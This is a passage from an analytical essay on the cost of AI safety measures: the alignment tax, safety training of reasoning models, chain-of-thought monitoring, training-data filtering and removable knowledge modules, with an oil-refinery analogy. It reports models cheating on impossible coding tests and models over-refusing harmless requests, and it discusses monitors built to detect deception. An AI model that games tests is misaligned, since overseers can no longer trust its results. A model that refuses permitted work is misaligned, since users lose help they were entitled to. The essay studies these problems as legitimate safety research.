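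Becht is also right that sulfuric acid introduces new risks. Spent acid contains sulfur dioxide, a toxic gas, and some of the hundreds of trucks that carry acid each month will have accidents. Exelus, whose technology competes with both acids, blames sulfuric acid for numerous accidents and deaths. Becht's claim that money spent on switching would not improve public safety is much harder to believe, because the sulfuric acid released in the 1991 test did not stay in the air, while the HF released in Nevada travelled for miles. Switching probably replaces a small chance of a catastrophe with more frequent accidents that harm fewer people. Most people who live near a refinery would accept that tradeoff, though acid truck drivers might reasonably dislike it.

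The argument about fuel is better. The alkylation unit is the only profitable outlet for some of what a refinery produces, so closing it would probably mean closing the cracking unit that feeds it too. Becht expects that a ban on HF would shut down four to nine refineries completely. Together they process about 700,000 barrels of crude a day and turn half of it into gasoline, about 4% of the American supply. Losing that gasoline could raise prices noticeably, especially on the West Coast, where replacement fuel is hard to get.

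Critics reply that they want a gradual phase-out, not a sudden ban. Goldsmith wants refineries to keep operating while they switch from hydrofluoric acid over the next decade or so. This would let refiners schedule the work around planned shutdowns and would avoid many of the shortages. It wouldn't help a refinery that is worth less than the new alkylation unit it would need.

### The rules in late 2026

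No federal rule requires refiners to give up HF. In 2017 the Obama administration adopted a rule requiring refineries to analyse safer technologies, but the first Trump administration repealed that requirement in 2019 before it took effect. The Biden administration brought it back in 2024. Mondaq's *RMP Rulemaking Redux* gives 10 May 2027 as the compliance deadline.

The 2024 rule requires every refinery with an HF alkylation unit to assess whether safer designs are practicable. Cost can't be the only consideration, as Trinity Consultants' *EPA Proposes Update to Risk Management Program (RMP) Rule* explains. The refinery must then adopt at least one practicable protective measure, but that could be a barrier or a set of smaller safeguards, so it could comply in full and keep its acid. Becht's summary table lists the assessment at $1 million to $2 million per refinery. Its text gives the cost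 of the assessment as $360 million to $1 billion, but the rest of that is the price of replacing the unit.

Even this duty may disappear before the deadline. In February 2026 the EPA proposed requiring the analysis only for new processes, according to National Law Review's *EPA Proposes to Revise RMP Regulations (Again)* (2026). The EPA argues that such analyses work best while engineers are still designing a process. The sunk-cost example supports that, but the change would exempt every HF unit now in operation. The proposal was not yet final in late September, when the environmental law group Earthjustice attacked it in *Five Things to Know About Chemical Disaster Prevention*.

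Three environmental groups sued in July 2025 to make the EPA regulate refinery HF under the Toxic Substances Control Act, after the agency rejected their petition. According to Random Lengths News' *Hydrogen Fluoride Refinery Suit Gets First Hearing In Federal Court* (2026), the EPA's main defence is that the danger to neighbours is too speculative to establish standing to sue. The judge agreed at first but let the groups refile. He heard the new version on 18 November 2026 and had not ruled by late that month.

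Southern California has twice come closer to a ban than Washington has. The regional air regulator's board voted in the early 1990s to phase out HF, but the decision was later reversed. In 2019 the board dropped a rule its staff had developed after the Torrance explosion and accepted the refineries' promise of voluntary improvements instead. Random Lengths News' *What Are They Hiding?* (2026) reports that California requires refineries to analyse safer alternatives, and that the Torrance group is suing two cities to see the results. The city of Torrance had released its refinery's report with the analysis and recommendations blacked out. Both refineries still use modified HF.

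### Converting alone

A refiner that gives up HF sells the same gasoline to the same customers and still ends up worse off than its rivals, because it has paid for a new unit and they haven't. The argument against lasting restraint relied on the claim that an AI developer, unlike a chemical company, has to remove part of what it sells. The refiners' experience makes that difference less important than it seemed.

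The cost would be small if all refiners paid it. Spread over 20 years of production, Green's $12 billion to $19 billion comes to roughly 8 to 12 cents per gallon of alkylate. Since alkylate is about 15% of gasoline, that is between one and two cents per gallon at the pump. Interest, demolition and extra acid would add to this, but pump prices change by more in an ordinary week. But a refiner that converts alone can't raise its price by even two cents, because customers can buy identical gasoline elsewhere, so the whole cost comes out of its profits.

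The first refinery to adopt a new process would also be paying to solve problems for its competitors. Paul Orum, a chemical safety expert, told Truthout that nobody wants to go first, since everyone would rather let another company fix the problems. He thought change might require a disaster or a regulation.

A regulation would still burden refiners unequally. Becht rightly complains that a ban would penalise only those that use HF. About half of American alkylate already comes from sulfuric acid units, whose owners would have nothing to convert. If competition from the sulfuric acid refiners kept gasoline prices down, the HF refiners might have to absorb much of the cost, even though the law applied to everyone.

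## Safety work that costs capability and safety work that adds it

An oil refiner that replaces its hydrofluoric acid with something safer does not make fuel that drivers will pay more for. AI safety work sometimes does improve the product. Training on human feedback, for example, made language models more truthful and also much better at following instructions. Some researchers therefore hope that developers will make AI safer for ordinary commercial reasons. That hope is reasonable for some kinds of safety work, but it mostly fails when the work removes an ability that customers want.

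### Paying the tax or reducing it

The alignment tax is what a developer gives up to make an AI system safe. If the tax is zero, nobody has a reason to deploy an unsafe system. At the other extreme, the safe system can't do anything useful, so people have to choose between unsafe AI and no AI. The actual tax is presumably somewhere in between.

In a 2020 talk, summarised in the reference entry *Alignment tax*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano distinguished two responses to the tax. One is to get developers to pay it, by persuading individual companies or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it, by speeding up work on kinds of AI that are easier to align or by making existing kinds easier to align. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) takes the second approach. Its method adds synthetic text to the data a model first learns from, so it needs no new algorithm, and it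 had only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

Whether the tax can be avoided depends partly on how it is defined. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "safety tax", another name for the same thing, as a loss of performance that safety training inevitably causes. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) define it as max(J₀ − J₁, 0), where J₀ and J₁ are a model's scores on reasoning tasks before and after safety training. This formula allows the tax to be zero, but it also gives zero when a model improves, so it can't show a gain. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate language models, recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that one must reduce the other.

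### The case for a negative tax

A negative alignment tax is the case in which safety work makes a system more useful or valuable, so that it pays for itself. The essay *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues that researchers should look for methods with this property. A closely related idea is the alignment windfall, an investment that a company expects to help align very advanced AI and also to raise its profits within 3 to 12 months. Together, the two ideas support an argument like this:

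1. Companies will keep building more capable AI, whatever safety researchers would prefer.
2. They adopt the methods they know of that make their products better.
3. Some alignment methods make products better.
4. So companies will adopt those methods even if they care little about safety.
5. So researchers should look for more of them, especially for the most serious risks.

The argument is attractive because companies need no persuading to do what is already profitable. But a company that discovers a profitable safety method has a reason to keep it secret, and if it does, its rivals' models get no safer. It is also only a hope that such methods will reduce the most serious risks, since a method can be good for business and do nothing to prevent a catastrophe. The essay itself warns that companies may present ordinary improvements as safety work.

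The essay's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind they prefer. This training made GPT-4 far more useful, and every major developer now uses some version of RLHF. The essay also quotes a 2022 paper in which Anthropic found that RLHF improved the capabilities of large models, while models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost some capability.

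Commenters on the essay raised a good objection. RLHF usually rewards both helpful and harmless answers. If raters judged answers only on helpfulness, the model would probably be at least as capable and refuse less often. So the tax is negative compared with a model that has had no RLHF, but may well be positive compared with one trained only to be helpful. The second comparison is more relevant to competition, because a careless rival would also use RLHF but wouldn't reward harmlessness.

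Another commenter pointed out that alignment research could improve AI on average while safe AI remained harder to build than dangerous AI. The essay's reply accepts this and claims only that methods which improve both safety and capability would be worth having.

### What human feedback did for GPT-3

The best early evidence comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The researchers started with GPT-3, which was trained to predict text from the internet and often didn't do what users asked. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and trained the model to imitate those answers. The contractors then ranked several of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers trained a second model to predict these rankings, and used its predictions as the reward for further training, which produced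 InstructGPT.

Raters preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to GPT-3's 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt included a few examples of the task. They also preferred the outputs of a version of InstructGPT with less than a hundredth as many parameters as GPT-3. On tasks where the answer should have come entirely from text in the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

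The training also lowered scores on two tests of reading comprehension (SQuAD and DROP), on a test of choosing plausible sentence endings (HellaSwag) and on translation from French to English. To limit this, the researchers had the model keep practising its original task, predicting ordinary text, while it learned from feedback. This made the drops smaller on every test without making raters like the answers less. InstructGPT then scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag but still lower on the other three. Keeping the model closer to its starting point worked less well.

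None of this was expensive. The last stage of training took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, under 2% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. Jan Leike, one of the paper's authors, put the cost of RLHF at 5 to 20% of the model's total cost, counting engineers, researchers and contractors.

The results on offensive text are less encouraging. InstructGPT produced about 25% less of it than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer. Without that request the advantage disappeared, and when the prompt asked for something offensive, InstructGPT was much more offensive than GPT-3. The version trained only to imitate the contractors was the least offensive, but raters liked it least, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect that it was writing very short or poor answers. Users seem to have gained mostly from a model that did as they asked, including users with bad intentions.

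The tax can also change as models improve. *Safety tax functions* treats the amount of safety a technology needs as a function of how capable it is. Developers can solve some problems permanently, but others, like computer security, keep returning as the technology changes. Anthropic's finding about larger models is encouraging, but it is weak evidence that the tax will also be negative for the next generation.

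### Safety training on reasoning models

The more recent evidence mostly concerns reasoning models, which write out a long series of intermediate steps before they answer. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of examples, DirectRefusal, put a short fixed thought before each refusal, while the other, SafeChain, contained long chains of reasoning about the request.

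Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, suspected that much of the damage came from the style of the examples, which other models or people had written. They had a smaller, 7-billion-parameter model rewrite each example in its own words. They discarded rewrites that rambled or commented on the task, used the original wording where a rewrite had failed, and trained the model on the resulting set. Both teams measured harmful answers on 1,000 prompts from the BeaverTails collection.

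| Model and safety examples | Average reasoning accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues, before safety training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| DirectRefusal | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| SafeChain | 56.3% | 30.8% |
| Xie and colleagues, before safety training | 57.8% | 55.1% |
| DirectRefusal | 18.5% | 1.2% |
| DirectRefusal, rewritten | 48.7% | 1.9% |
| STAR-1 | 40.7% | 17.1% |
| STAR-1, rewritten | 44.1% | 4.8% |
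| R1-ACT | 21.1% | 40.0% |
| R1-ACT, rewritten | 42.3% | 39.9% |

The two teams used different reasoning tests, so accuracy figures can be compared only within each team's results. Huang and colleagues' model scored 40.8% before it was trained to reason, so safety training with DirectRefusal more than cancelled the gain from reasoning training. The safety training took about ten minutes on eight graphics processors, so a developer looking only at spending would have thought it almost free.

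Huang and colleagues concluded that the trade-off seemed unavoidable with this way of building a model, which now looks too pessimistic. Rewriting recovered 30 of the 39 points that the smaller model had lost with DirectRefusal, with almost no increase in harmful answers, and rewriting the STAR-1 examples improved both safety and reasoning. But even with the rewritten examples, the model scored 9 to 16 points lower than it had at the start.

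Other researchers have changed the training method. *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) reports that a small adjustment added to the model, in place of retraining all its parameters, gives comparable safety and keeps reasoning close to its original level. Sun and colleagues calculate which change to the parameters would most improve safety, and which would most improve reasoning. Writing these directions as *s* and *r*, they leave *s* alone unless it would harm reasoning, and otherwise replace it with

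s − (s·r / |r|²) r

which removes only the part of *s* that points against *r*. If *r* is (1, 0) and *s* is (−1, 1), the corrected step is (0, 1), which still improves safety and leaves reasoning where it was.

They claim this effectively eliminates the tax in models with 1.5 billion to 671 billion parameters. The mathematical guarantee covers only very small steps and the reasoning tasks in the training mix. When the two directions conflict badly, the correction also removes much of the safety improvement. To avoid this, they keep the reasoning examples that conflict least with safety, which may give the least protection to the skills that conflict most, and these could easily include dual-use skills.

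These experiments don't show how much capability leading developers lose by making their models safer. Most of the large losses come from training a public model only on safety examples, whereas a company can mix those examples with other training, as OpenAI did in 2022. The losses, such as worse performance at mathematics, were also unintended, so better methods could in principle eliminate them.

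### Keeping a model's reasoning readable

Developers can also use extra computing power to make AI safer. A second model can read a reasoning model's intermediate steps, known as its chain of thought, and look for signs of cheating or deception. *Monitoring Monitorability*, by Guan, Wang and colleagues, measured how well this works. The paper's score is the share of misbehaviour the monitor catches multiplied by the share of innocent cases it correctly clears. A perfect monitor scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.25.

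OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compares a family of models at equal levels of capability, the largest trained with about 100 times the pretraining computation of the smallest. A developer could often replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks for longer, and get reasoning that is much easier to monitor. The paper calls the extra computation and small loss of capability that this involves a "monitorability tax". OpenAI trained each model only once, so some of the differences could be due to chance. The comparison also ignores the time users spend waiting for an answer, which would matter to customers who pay for speed.

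This tax may also be reducible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) describes an extra stage of training that strengthens the statistical link between a model's written reasoning and its output. In three models whose reasoning had become a poor guide to their behaviour, it restored most or all of the lost monitorability. If the extra training proves cheap, developers might not need the smaller, slower model.

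### Spending heavily on a few tasks

Developers may be able to afford an expensive safeguard if they rarely use it. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* (Gooen, 2026) proposes reserving expensive, specialised AI agents for the less than 1% of tasks that carry catastrophic risk.

If a developer handles 100 tasks that cost $1 each, and safeguards make one of them ten times as expensive, the total cost rises from $100 to $109, or by 9%. If risky tasks make up a share *p* of costs without safeguards, and safeguards multiply the cost of those tasks by *m*, the total cost rises by a fraction *p*(*m* − 1).

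| Risky tasks as a share of ordinary cost | Cost multiplied by | Rise in total cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.9% |
| 1% | 10 | 9% |
| 1% | 100 | 99% |
| 10% | 10 | 90% |

In Gooen's example, safeguards make 0.1% of actions a hundred times as expensive, which he rounds to a 10% increase in total cost. This result depends heavily on the 0.1%, since the same safeguards on 1% of actions would almost double the total. The percentage also has to measure the share of cost before safeguards, not the share of tasks. If the risky tasks are long and difficult, 1% of tasks could easily account for 10% of the computation.

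Someone also has to find the risky tasks. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen suggests learning which tasks are most critical, or designing work so that the critical part is small and separate, as when a company gives only a few employees access to its bank account. Screening adds overhead to every task, and any risky task it misses gets only the ordinary safeguards. Gooen concedes that the plan would fail if risk were spread widely across tasks, though he doubts that it is.

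One commenter objected that developers already screen every prompt for danger. The reply, in the same discussion, was that existing filters mainly refuse hazardous requests, while the proposal is about tasks like changing a critical database. That is sensible, but it makes the proposal less relevant to capability restraint. The database's owner wants the job done carefully and may pay ten times as much for it, whereas a refused customer pays nothing. If the refused 1% of requests brought in 10% of a developer's revenue, refusing them would cost the developer that 10%, however cheap the filter was.

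### Giving users what they want and taking it away

Human feedback added value to GPT-3 by making its existing abilities easier to use. Removing a dangerous ability can't add value in the same way, because users who wanted that ability lose it. Better technique might prevent accidental damage to a model's mathematical ability, but it can't prevent this deliberate loss. The removal might still be worthwhile, but the benefit would have to come from something other than those users' experience of the product.

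Fixing over-refusal, in which a model turns down harmless requests, pleases users and needn't make the model more dangerous. Excessive caution in answers is a similar fault. When Ouyang and colleagues asked InstructGPT what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that there was no way to predict this accurately. Fixing these faults isn't a counterexample, because the developer is only recovering value that its own training destroyed. At best, it still loses the value of the dangerous requests. With dual-use capabilities it may lose more, since the model often can't distinguish a bank's request from a criminal's.

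Reliability is a much better case for a negative tax. Guan and colleagues gave models programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, and some models cheated to pass the tests. No customer wants to pay for that, so training or monitoring that prevents it makes the product better. But reliability makes a model better at whatever the user asks for, including harmful tasks. A model that finds software flaws more reliably is worth more to criminals as well as banks. Similarly, InstructGPT produced more offensive text than GPT-3 when asked to.

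Some customers will pay for a product they can trust. Elicit, a company that makes an AI research assistant, breaks research questions into small steps because its users stake their reputations on the answers. Volvo built a brand on crumple zones and airbags. These measures protect the buyer and, in a car, the passengers. Making a model unable to find software flaws mainly protects strangers, so buyers have less reason to pay for it.

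Removing a capability can make a model easier to sell when the buyer and the user are different people. A school might pay more for a chatbot that refuses some of its pupils' requests, even though the pupils would prefer one that didn't. This exception probably covers a fair amount of ordinary content filtering. It doesn't help much with the ability to find software flaws, because a bank's security team wants to use that ability itself. The bank would also like criminals not to have it, but no single developer can sell the bank that protection while other developers supply the criminals.

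## Never training a capability compared with withholding it

A developer that decides most customers shouldn't have a dangerous capability can leave it out of the model, or train it in and then withhold it. Leaving it out means nobody can steal it from the developer. But withholding is commercially attractive, because the developer can use the capability itself and may be able to sell it later.

### Five points at which to hold back

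The earliest point at which a company can forgo a capability is before the model is trained. If the company declines to train the model, or pauses the training run, neither the hazard nor the product exists.

A company that does train a model can first filter dangerous material out of the training data. This also counts as removing the hazard if the filter works and the model doesn't acquire the capability another way.

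Removing knowledge from a finished model is harder to classify. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) argues that existing unlearning methods tend to suppress the expression of hazardous knowledge and leave the knowledge itself in the model. That makes them add-on safeguards. Cutting out the parameters that hold the knowledge is closer to removing the hazard. Retraining generally restores a suppressed capability more easily than one the model never learned or one whose parameters were cut out. However, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) found that developers can make removal after training more lasting by using more computing power.

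The last two points leave the capability intact, so both rely on add-on safeguards. A company can finish a model but not release it, and restrict access to the weights, or it can release the model and have it refuse dangerous requests. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that safeguards of this second kind met the company's own standard for capabilities related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

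| Where the developer holds back | Legitimate uses lost | Chance to sell later | Use inside the company | What a thief gets | Reversing a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not training | All of them | Only after paying for training | None | Nothing | Train the model later |
| Filtering the data | Mostly in the filtered subject and its neighbours | Only after more training | None | A model without the capability | Usually more training |
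| Removing knowledge afterwards | Similar, sometimes with wider damage | Kept, if the company keeps the original | Kept, if the company keeps the original | Depends on which copy | Go back to the original |
| Not releasing | All outside use | Kept | Kept | Everything | Release the model |
| Refusing requests | Refused requests, including harmless ones | Kept | Kept | Everything | Change the filter |

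A company that withholds a capability still has it, which is both the main advantage of withholding and the main danger. Its engineers can use the model to look for flaws in the company's own software, but a thief who copies the weights can also use it to look for flaws in any other software.

Restrictions added at later points are also easier to reverse. If a filter on requests proves too strict, the company can loosen it the same day. A mistake in the training data may not show up until the model has finished training, and Bengio and colleagues warn that experiments on pretraining data can be expensive, error-prone and slow to give results. Open-weight releases are the exception, because a developer can't recall copies of the weights once it has published them, so it has to remove anything dangerous beforehand.

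### What filtering removes

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report what is probably the most thorough public experiment. They trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens (word fragments). To keep out knowledge related to biological weapons, they drew up a list of technical terms and flagged any document that contained at least two of them.

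The strictest filter removed every flagged document, or 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of a smaller set used in the final stage. In a less strict version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents in the final-stage set and restored about half of them. The researchers replaced the removed text so that every model was trained on the same amount. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training.

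O'Brien and colleagues measured the effect with the biology questions from WMDP, a multiple-choice test of knowledge related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Guessing should score 25%, but they noticed that always choosing the longest answer scores 46%. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a harder version in which the model had to judge each answer separately. The filtered models did worse than the unfiltered one on both versions, and no better than chance on the harder one. The filtered models showed no apparent loss in general knowledge, common sense or reading comprehension.

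However, these were weak models. The researchers stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, and they never trained any of the models to follow instructions. A leading commercial model has far more ability to lose, and these results can't show whether filtering would reduce that ability.

Anthropic's experiment gave a less impressive result. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of medium-sized models, removing harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from the training data of one model in each pair. Filtering lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction because it removed 2.9 of the 8.7 points by which the unfiltered model beat chance, though that model had little measurable knowledge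 to begin with. Standard tests of general knowledge, code and prose showed no significant drop, and the results for mathematics were noisy.

A more aggressive filter removes more ordinary chemistry and biology. Developers also can't easily tell in advance which filter will work. Of the classifiers Chen and colleagues tried, the one that best identified harmful documents in an AI-written test set did badly in actual training. When they added it as a second check, the resulting model had slightly more knowledge of weapons than a model trained without any filter.

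Filters remove harmless material partly because documents mix subjects. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that the classifier from *Deep Ignorance* can catch 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of what it then flags is hazardous. Mixed documents also cause filters to miss material they are meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model trained on English web pages, picked up some basic French from phrases scattered through those pages.

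This is why Rathi and Radford filtered individual word fragments in their medical experiment. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and filtering either fragments or whole documents worked better as the models grew. An unfiltered model could match the medical performance of their largest fragment-filtered model with about 1/7,000 of the training computation, compared with about 1/30 when they removed whole documents. Filtering fragments slightly reduced the model's ability in biology, the subject closest to medicine that they wanted to keep.

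It isn't clear how much leading companies filter their training data. Fortune (2025) quotes OpenAI's statement that it filtered hazardous biosecurity knowledge from the training data of its open-weight model. Stella Biderman, who had the original idea for the *Deep Ignorance* experiment, told the magazine that companies avoid giving details of their pretraining for competitive and copyright reasons. Outsiders therefore can't check how much capability a commercial model loses through filtering.

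### What the option to sell later is worth

A company that withholds a capability can sell it later but doesn't have to. The value of having that choice is called option value. Suppose there is a chance *p* that selling the capability becomes acceptable, perhaps because safeguards improve, and that later sales would bring in a profit of *V*. A company that never trained the capability would first have to spend *R* on training it, and wouldn't bother if *R* were larger than *V*. The option is therefore worth

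*p* × (the smaller of *V* and *R*)

In an invented case, a capability has a 30% chance of being sold, would bring in $300 million in profit before training costs, and costs $100 million to train. A company that trained the capability but withheld it expects to make $90 million. A company that never trained it expects $60 million, because it would have to pay for the training before it could sell. The $30 million difference is the value of having the option to sell without paying for training first.

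Keeping the option also costs money. If the company spends $15 million guarding the model, and there is a 2% chance of a theft that would cost it $1 billion, the expected cost is $35 million. The company would then do slightly better never to train the capability, even if it cared only about its own profits. If the chance of selling were 60%, the option would be worth $60 million, and withholding the capability would be better.

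The formula probably exaggerates the cost of leaving a capability out. Developers replace their models often, so a company could add the missing material when it trains its next model, without paying for an extra training run. The delay could still matter a great deal if a rival was already selling the same capability.

Plain facts are even easier to restore. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models could still answer questions about dangerous biology when given a passage that contained the answer. They suggest that a company could connect a filtered model to a database of dual-use knowledge for trusted customers only. A malicious user who already had the right documents could do something similar, but he would learn little from the model that he couldn't read for himself.

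### Putting the knowledge in a removable part

Some researchers have tried to let developers keep a capability without giving it to every user. Their methods confine dangerous knowledge to certain parameters, which the developer can remove from some copies of the model and leave in others.

Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, reserving a small part of each layer for biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. Articles labelled as biology could change only the reserved parameters. The researchers used a sample of the other articles to train the rest of the model to work without the reserved parameters, which they set to zero after training.

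The resulting model had less knowledge of biology than models trained on filtered data, but more knowledge of neighbouring subjects, such as medicine and chemistry, than a model trained on data filtered to remove those subjects as a precaution. It needed about 5 to 6% more training computation to match an ordinary model on general subjects. That would be a substantial expense for a leading developer, but much smaller than the cost of training a second model.

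*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to several subjects at once. Its method, GRAM, adds a small module for each subject, which the developer can switch on or off. The paper tested GRAM on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In the main experiment, on an 800-million-parameter model, four modules held knowledge of virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp, a fairly rare programming language. Switching each one on or off gives 16 combinations, so a virologist could in principle get a model with knowledge of virology but not of nuclear physics.

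The usual way to get this result is to train a separate model on differently filtered data for each kind of customer. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with five such models and found that it performed about as well with a fifth of the training computation. GRAM also removed more of the unwanted capability when labelling was incomplete. When only half the training data had labels, a GRAM model with its modules switched off predicted text in the removed subjects about as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through training, compared with 85% for filtered models. Some of the remaining ability in both cases is general command of the language, which any model would learn.

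The same experiments suggest that adding a missing subject later may be cheap. The researchers trained a model without any of the four subjects and then taught it each one through a small add-on set of parameters. This worked about as well as GRAM, as long as they used one add-on at a time. If that held for commercial models, *R* would be much smaller than the cost of a full training run. But the four subjects together made up only about 1% of the data, and Roland and colleagues say their setup favoured the add-ons. Shilov and colleagues cite evidence that teaching a subject after pretraining may work less well than including it from the start.

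Neither method helps a company that has already trained its model, which is the problem Jin and colleagues address. They used three open-weight mixture-of-experts models, including Qwen3.5-35B and Gemma-4-26B, which have roughly 35 billion and 26 billion parameters. In such models, a router sends each word fragment to a few of many small subnetworks, or "experts". The researchers added eight new experts to each mixture-of-experts layer and trained the router to send hazardous text to them. They then removed the new experts and applied a light unlearning method to the remaining model. Putting the experts back gives authorised users a full version.

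They carried out the procedure once for biology and once for cybersecurity. These are the results for Qwen3.5, before any further training.

| Version | WMDP biology | General knowledge | WMDP cybersecurity | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2% | 82.4% | 57.6% | 82.4% |
| Full version, after biology procedure | 80.8% | 80.1% | – | – |
| Public version, after biology procedure | 32.4% | 77.2% | – | – |
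| Full version, after cybersecurity procedure | – | – | 46.5% | 81.4% |
| Public version, after cybersecurity procedure | – | – | 28.2% | 80.7% |

Jin and colleagues say that removing the biology experts changes the general knowledge score by less than 3 points, which is the difference between the full and public versions. The public version scored 5.2 points lower than the original model, and that figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether to use the method. Most of the loss was in neighbouring subjects, as in the filtering experiments. Biology and health account for 15% of the questions on the general test but more than half of the decline.

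Sometimes the damage extended to other capabilities. After the cybersecurity procedure, the public version of Gemma 4 solved 53.6% of a set of mathematics problems, compared with 71.4% for the original. Ordinary training afterwards raised its score to 69.9%.

Authorised users also get a somewhat weaker model. The full version of Qwen3.5 scored 11 points lower on cybersecurity than the original, and after further training a gap of 2 to 6 points remained across all three models and both subjects. The method therefore preserves most, but not all, of the developer's option to sell the capability.

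Removable parts do little about theft from the company itself, because even if the public version is safe to steal, the full version has to exist somewhere for anyone to use it. Roland and colleagues also warn that their method would complicate production, and they don't know how it interacts with later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions. Anthropic, whose researchers worked on GRAM, says it hasn't used the method in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

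### Evo 2 and the missing viruses

The developers of Evo 2, a DNA model announced in February 2025, deliberately excluded viruses that can infect human cells from its training data, presumably because a model trained on them might help someone design a more dangerous virus. Evo 2 learns to predict the next letter of a genome much as a language model learns to predict the next word. *Genomic language models could transform medicine but not yet* reports that it has 40 billion parameters and was trained on more than 9.3 trillion letters.

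*The time window before biological AI spreads* reports that the exclusion weakened both the model's grasp of human viral sequences and its predictions about them. Those predictions could help virologists work out what a mutation does, so the model became less useful for legitimate research too. The data was unusually easy to filter because genome databases generally record which organism a sequence came from, so nobody needed a classifier to identify the viral genomes.

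*Protein Set Transformer* reports that the developers of ESM3-open, a model of proteins, also filtered viral sequences from its training data. The public server for AlphaFold 3, which predicts the shapes of proteins, instead refuses requests about certain viral proteins. AlphaFold's developers could lift that restriction for a vaccine laboratory at any time, but Evo 2's developers would first have to train their model on the missing viruses.

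Leaving viruses out of Evo 2's training data didn't stop others from building a model for them. *Predicting the evolutionary and functional landscapes of viruses* says that technical and biosafety challenges had constrained the use of the Evo and ESM models in virology, and it introduces LucaVirus, a model built for viruses. LucaVirus may not do everything that Evo 2 could have done with the full data, but it gave an alternative to virologists who found Evo 2 unhelpful, and also to anyone who intended harm.

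### Coding

Evo 2's developers could identify the genomes they wanted to exclude from training, but no similar collection of text makes a model good at breaking into computers. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, work out what it does and notice where this differs from what the programmer intended, and it needs the same skills to fix an ordinary bug.

Filtering training data seems to work best when the danger lies in specialised knowledge. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds it more effective for broad areas of knowledge than for narrow behaviours. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) cites emerging evidence that developers can produce models without complex scientific knowledge, but not without simpler tendencies such as toxicity. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that this is because precise facts come from a small share of the training documents,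 while rudeness requires no particular knowledge.

Hacking draws on both facts and general skill. A filter can remove published attack methods and descriptions of known flaws, but it can't remove the ability to reason about code without making the model worse at programming. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) treats it as an open question whether filtering can limit capabilities as closely intertwined as offensive hacking and defensive security. It also asks whether dangerous capabilities can emerge from data that has passed a filter. Coding seems a likely place for this, since a model could learn to recognize mistakes from millions of harmless bug fixes.

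The cybersecurity results from the removable-part experiments look encouraging, but they don't settle this. Jin and colleagues reduced Qwen3.5's score on WMDP's cybersecurity questions to near the level of guessing, but those questions test what a model knows about attacks, not whether it can carry one out. Their tests of the model's ordinary abilities covered general knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but not programming. Roland and colleagues trained their cybersecurity module on research papers, and trained the main part of the model on code in every language except Lisp. They concede that when a dangerous capability overlaps heavily with a useful one, clean separation may be impossible by any method.

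A developer could still take partial measures, such as leaving working attack code out of the training data and not training the model on hacking exercises. This would probably make the model less useful to an unskilled criminal, but a strong programmer with a search engine could recover much of what was missing, and a strong model might too.

To go further, the developer would have to make the model worse at programming in general and give up much of its coding business. A company that isn't willing to do that can only withhold the capability, as Anthropic did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

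## What the developer loses and what society loses

A developer that withholds a capability loses the profit from selling it, which is the private cost of restraint. The social cost is the net loss to everyone, including the developer, its rivals, its customers and the people the capability might have harmed. It can be much larger than the private cost. It can also be negative, in which case society gains even though the developer loses money.

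### A small model

Suppose a capability earns its developer a profit of *p*, gives users benefits worth *s* more than they pay, and causes other people an expected harm of *h*. Economists call *s* the users' surplus. If the developer withholds the capability, a share *r* of the use moves to rivals that sell something equivalent. The developer loses *p*, while society loses

(1 − *r*)(*p* + *s* − *h*)

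The factor (1 − *r*) is there because use that moves to rivals still produces the same profit, benefits and harm. When the result is negative, society gains.

The table shows three invented cases in which *p* is $100 million and *s* is $400 million. It gives each group's gain or loss, in millions of dollars, when the developer withholds the capability.

| | *h* = 700, *r* = 0 | *h* = 700, *r* = 0.9 | *h* = 300, *r* = 0 |
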